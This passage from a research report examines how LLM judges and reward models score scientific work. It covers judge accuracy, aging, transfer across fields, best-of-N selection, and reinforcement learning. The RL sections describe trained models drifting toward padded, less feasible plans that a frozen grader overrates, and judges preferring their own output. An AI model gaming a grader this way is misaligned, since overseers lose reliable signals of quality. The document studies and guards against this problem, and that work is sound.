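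The training labels were scores on specific criteria rather than votes. A judge received 1.5 points for the right score, 0.5 for a wrong but valid one, and less for an unusable reply. SciRM-Ref was then trained in a second stage to review its own explanation. It received one point for correcting a wrong score and half a point for keeping a right one, and it lost one point for changing a right one.

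| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model | SciRM | SciRM-Ref | GPT-5.2 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related-work sections (in training) | 76% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| Usefulness of peer reviews (in training) | 49% | 71% | 69% | 59% | 60% |
| Agreement of novelty assessments (new) | 71% | 61% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Revised paragraphs (new) | 73% | 78% | 78% | 80% | 84% |

On peer reviews, the trained judges beat much larger models by about ten points. The evidence is weak for Şahinuç and colleagues' conclusion that their judges also generalize to new tasks. In the novelty task, a judge decides whether two summaries agree about a paper's novelty, and they do in 56 of the 76 pairs. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 74%, the same as SciRM-Ref. On revised paragraphs, both judges improved on their starting model by five points but trailed Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar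 size, which scored 81%.

### How trained judges age

A trained judge learns from answers that existed when its labels were made, but later models write different ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted nine open models into two groups by their scores on olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers paired right and wrong answers from the same model, trained three judges by three methods on one group's answers, and tested them on both groups. A judge got credit only if it chose the right answer whichever of the two came first.

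Judges trained on the weaker models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers. Some of this drop may be unrelated to age, since stronger models probably make subtler mistakes. The gain from retraining is better evidence because it is measured by comparing two judges on the same answers. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on the weaker models' answers.

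Replacing an old judge loses little on the weaker models' answers, where the new judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. Updating an old judge can also work nearly as well as training a new one. When Singh and colleagues trained the old judges further on the newer answers, two of the three came within a point of a judge trained only on newer answers.

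New questions lowered the judges' scores more than new models did. The judges scored up to 10.2 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. A judge can therefore score well on a developer's fixed set of questions and do worse on an arena, where visitors ask their own.

The study probably understates how much judges trained on votes lose accuracy over time. Its labels record which answer is correct, so they don't reflect changes in what voters expect. Its models also came out within a year of one another, so its comparison of "old" and "new" models is mostly a comparison of weak and strong ones.

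### From one field to another

A judge also learns the standards of the people who supplied its labels. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained judges on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict, from titles and abstracts, which paper had more citations. Citations record what a research community uses, though they aren't votes. The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, and GPT-5.4 was right on 81.6%, a difference within sampling error.

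Tong and colleagues also trained a version of the judge on computer science papers alone.

| Field tested | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

The narrower training gave nearly the full benefit in computer science but well under half of it in physics and mathematics. The judge still improved in every field, so some of what it learned applies across fields. But when Tong and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, the computer science version did as well overall as the version trained on all fields (81.8% against 81.5%).

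A judge trained on votes could lose more than this, because voters differ in what they want as well as in their subject. A judge trained on the votes of SciArena's graduate students, for example, would have to be tested separately on the votes of practicing doctors.

### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest way to improve a model's answers with a judge is best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

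How much this helps depends on how often the judge picks the answer most people would prefer, and accuracy on single votes understates that. o3 matched 65.1% of the votes in SciArena-Eval, but some of its misses were on votes that went against the majority. If every pair split researchers 90 to 10, o3 picked the majority's answer 69% of the time. If 64% of pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly split, it picked the majority's answer on 74% of the unanimous pairs. The ceiling on single-vote accuracy matters here because misses that only reflect an unusual voter would not mislead a selection.

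Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and so do the judge's errors. A judge that picks the better of two answers with probability $a$ then has a correlation of $\sin(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2}))$ with quality. The expected gain from choosing among N answers is

$$\text{gain} = m_N \, \sin\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Here $m_N$ is how many standard deviations the best of N answers lies above the average. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the correlation is 0.59.

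| Answers to choose from | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a 70% judge | Gain in length if the 70% judge's errors all come from a taste for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.04 | 1.43 |

A judge with 70% accuracy choosing among 16 answers does about as well as a perfect judge choosing among four. Random errors make selection less efficient, but generating more answers can make up for them.

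The last column describes a judge that is also right 70% of the time, but whose errors all come from a bias toward longer answers, where length is unrelated to quality. It selects answers as good as those the other 70% judge selects but much longer than average, and the extra length grows with N. If very long answers annoy readers, the extra length eventually cancels the gain in quality.

A judge will usually be less accurate when comparing one model's answers to the same question than on a benchmark, because those answers tend to be close in quality and judges do worst on close pairs.

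### Reinforcement learning from a judge

Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a second model by reinforcement learning. This model reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, it wrote a group of ideas, and the judge compared every idea with every other. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of four, the rewards might be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Training then made the model more likely to write the ideas that scored above the group's average and less likely to write those that scored below it, and the process repeated with new papers.

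Random errors by the judge slow training without changing its direction, just as errors spread evenly across models shrink a model's lead in a ranking without reversing it. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the gap in reward between the best and worst ideas shrinks from 100 points to 40, and training needs about six times as many comparisons ($1/0.4^2$) to get an equally reliable signal.

A judge's consistent preference doesn't average out during training. Suppose one answer in ten contains needless detail. Between otherwise equal answers, the judge picks the one with needless detail 55% of the time, while people pick it 45% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds of needless detail by the judge's odds, 55 to 45, the share of such answers rises from 10% to 45% after ten rounds and to 86% after twenty. People's preference for the plainer answer has no effect because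 training uses only the judge's choices.

This preference would barely show in an accuracy figure. On pairs that differ only in needless detail, the judge would match 49.5% of votes, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Even if all 2,000 items in SciArena-Eval were such pairs, the margin of error would be four times that difference.

### Research plans graded by a copy of the same model

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans and then asked experts to judge the result. They first had language models extract a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. For example, one goal was to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools for use by language models, and one requirement was that the system run without manual work.

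For each goal, Qwen3-30B wrote eight plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. Only the copy had the ten requirements and a reference plan. It also had seven general guidelines, including that a plan should be specific and shouldn't waste effort. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans had become much longer in early experiments.

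The grader's scores rose throughout training. As a check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, grade plans from different stages. After about 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4's scores began to diverge from the smaller grader's. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the smaller grader to score them too highly. The researchers used the version from step 100.

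Twenty-five experts then compared that version's plans with the original model's on 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question put to the experts | Share won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
| More thorough and sound | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
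| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model is better overall. When all three experts agreed, they chose it 31 times and the original twice. But on economy of cost and effort, the small grader's marks rose during training while people's opinion and Claude's marks fell. The experts' low rating for feasibility is consistent with Claude's marks.

This is only a partial case of a model improving with its judge but getting worse with people. The researchers limited the length of the plans and stopped early to prevent a worse one. Experts saw no plans from later in training, so we don't know whether they would eventually have preferred the original model overall.

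Goel and colleagues also compared three leading models with the experts' majority verdicts on the same plans.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |

The percentages make the judges look better than they were. Experts chose the trained model's plan in 70% of individual verdicts, and their majority probably chose it slightly more often. A judge that always picked that plan would have matched the experts about as often as Gemini or GPT-5 did. Kappa corrects for this, and by that measure only GPT-5 agreed with the experts reasonably well. The margins of error are also wide, at 9 to 11 points on each percentage.

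Claude's poor result is awkward because the researchers relied on Claude to decide when to stop. That was a different task, checking plans against written requirements, but Claude was far stricter than the experts there too. When experts considered a requirement met, Claude marked it as met only about a third of the time. It still correctly detected the decline in economy, which a judge with the wrong standard can do as long as the standard stays the same.

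### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Benchmark accuracy is not all that matters when developers choose a judge for training. To compare two judges directly, Tong and colleagues trained the same idea-writing model twice, once with their small citation judge, which was right on 77.3% of test pairs, and once with the untrained model behind that judge, which was right on 58.1%. They then compared each resulting model's ideas head to head with those of the original idea writer.

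| Judge used in training | Accuracy on citations | Win rate, papers from the training period | Win rate, later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation judge | 77.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same model, untrained | 58.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The more accurate judge produced the better model, but the difference in win rate was about half the difference in accuracy, and even the weaker judge led to a large improvement. One would expect this if many of the weaker judge's errors were random, but there is another possible explanation. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided the contests by majority vote, and no person read the ideas for the comparison. If language models tend to favor the same kind of research proposal, training with any of them as the judge would raise the win rate.

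Other training choices can matter more than the choice of judge. In preliminary runs with a smaller plan writer, Goel and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter grader with the 30-billion-parameter one. The share of requirements met, as graded by Claude, rose from 21.7% to 23.3%, though part of that gain may be due to longer training. Removing a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point raised the share further, to 29.7%. Developers often use this penalty to stop a model from drifting towards outputs that fool the judge, so an outside check is more important without it.

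A benchmark's format affects how well it predicts a judge's performance in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The four-way choice in RewardBench 2 is close to best-of-N with N set to 4. No fixed set of answers can reproduce reinforcement learning, because the model's answers change during training. A judge may never have seen the kind of padded plan that appears after 150 steps, and its accuracy on older answers doesn't show how it will grade one. Developers can test this by having people vote on answers from late in training and measuring how often the judge agrees with them.

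### Long work that few people can check

Experts in the study by Goel and colleagues spent 225 hours on 100 research goals. Longer work takes more time to check, and fewer people are qualified to check it, so it is more tempting to leave the checking to an automated judge.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they grade by the standards they apply to human work. They note that this takes more effort than most benchmarks. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

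A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. That would be a serious fault in a judge used for training, because training a model on its own grades would do little to make its reports more like the better human ones.

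There is a good case for using judges with sources and rubrics for such checks. A rubric breaks a vague question about quality into smaller ones that are easier to check. Experts rated 84% of the automatically extracted requirements in the research-plan study as necessary for a good plan. When Goel and colleagues removed the specific requirements from the grader's prompt in preliminary runs, the share of requirements met fell from 29.7% to 20.9%, and removing the general guidelines lowered it to 19.8%. A model trained without any expert verdicts wrote plans that experts preferred. Judges can also grade every plan at every step of training, which no group of experts could do.

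The argument for using experts is based on what the rubric and the grader missed. The guidelines included economy of effort, but the grader still got it wrong. Claude caught the mistake only because it was stronger than the model being trained. As Goel and colleagues point out, developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use. They can use a different model of similar strength, but leading models make many of the same errors.

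Expert verdicts on a random sample of finished work, collected at intervals during training, would show whether people's opinion is still rising with the judge's score. Experts should answer separate questions about each quality, because an overall verdict of 70% hid the 36% on feasibility. About 100 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a problem of that size, and at 45 minutes each they would take 75 hours. That is a lot of time for one checkpoint, but it is a third of what Goel and colleagues spent on their final evaluation, and it could reveal the problem while there is still time to change the rubric.
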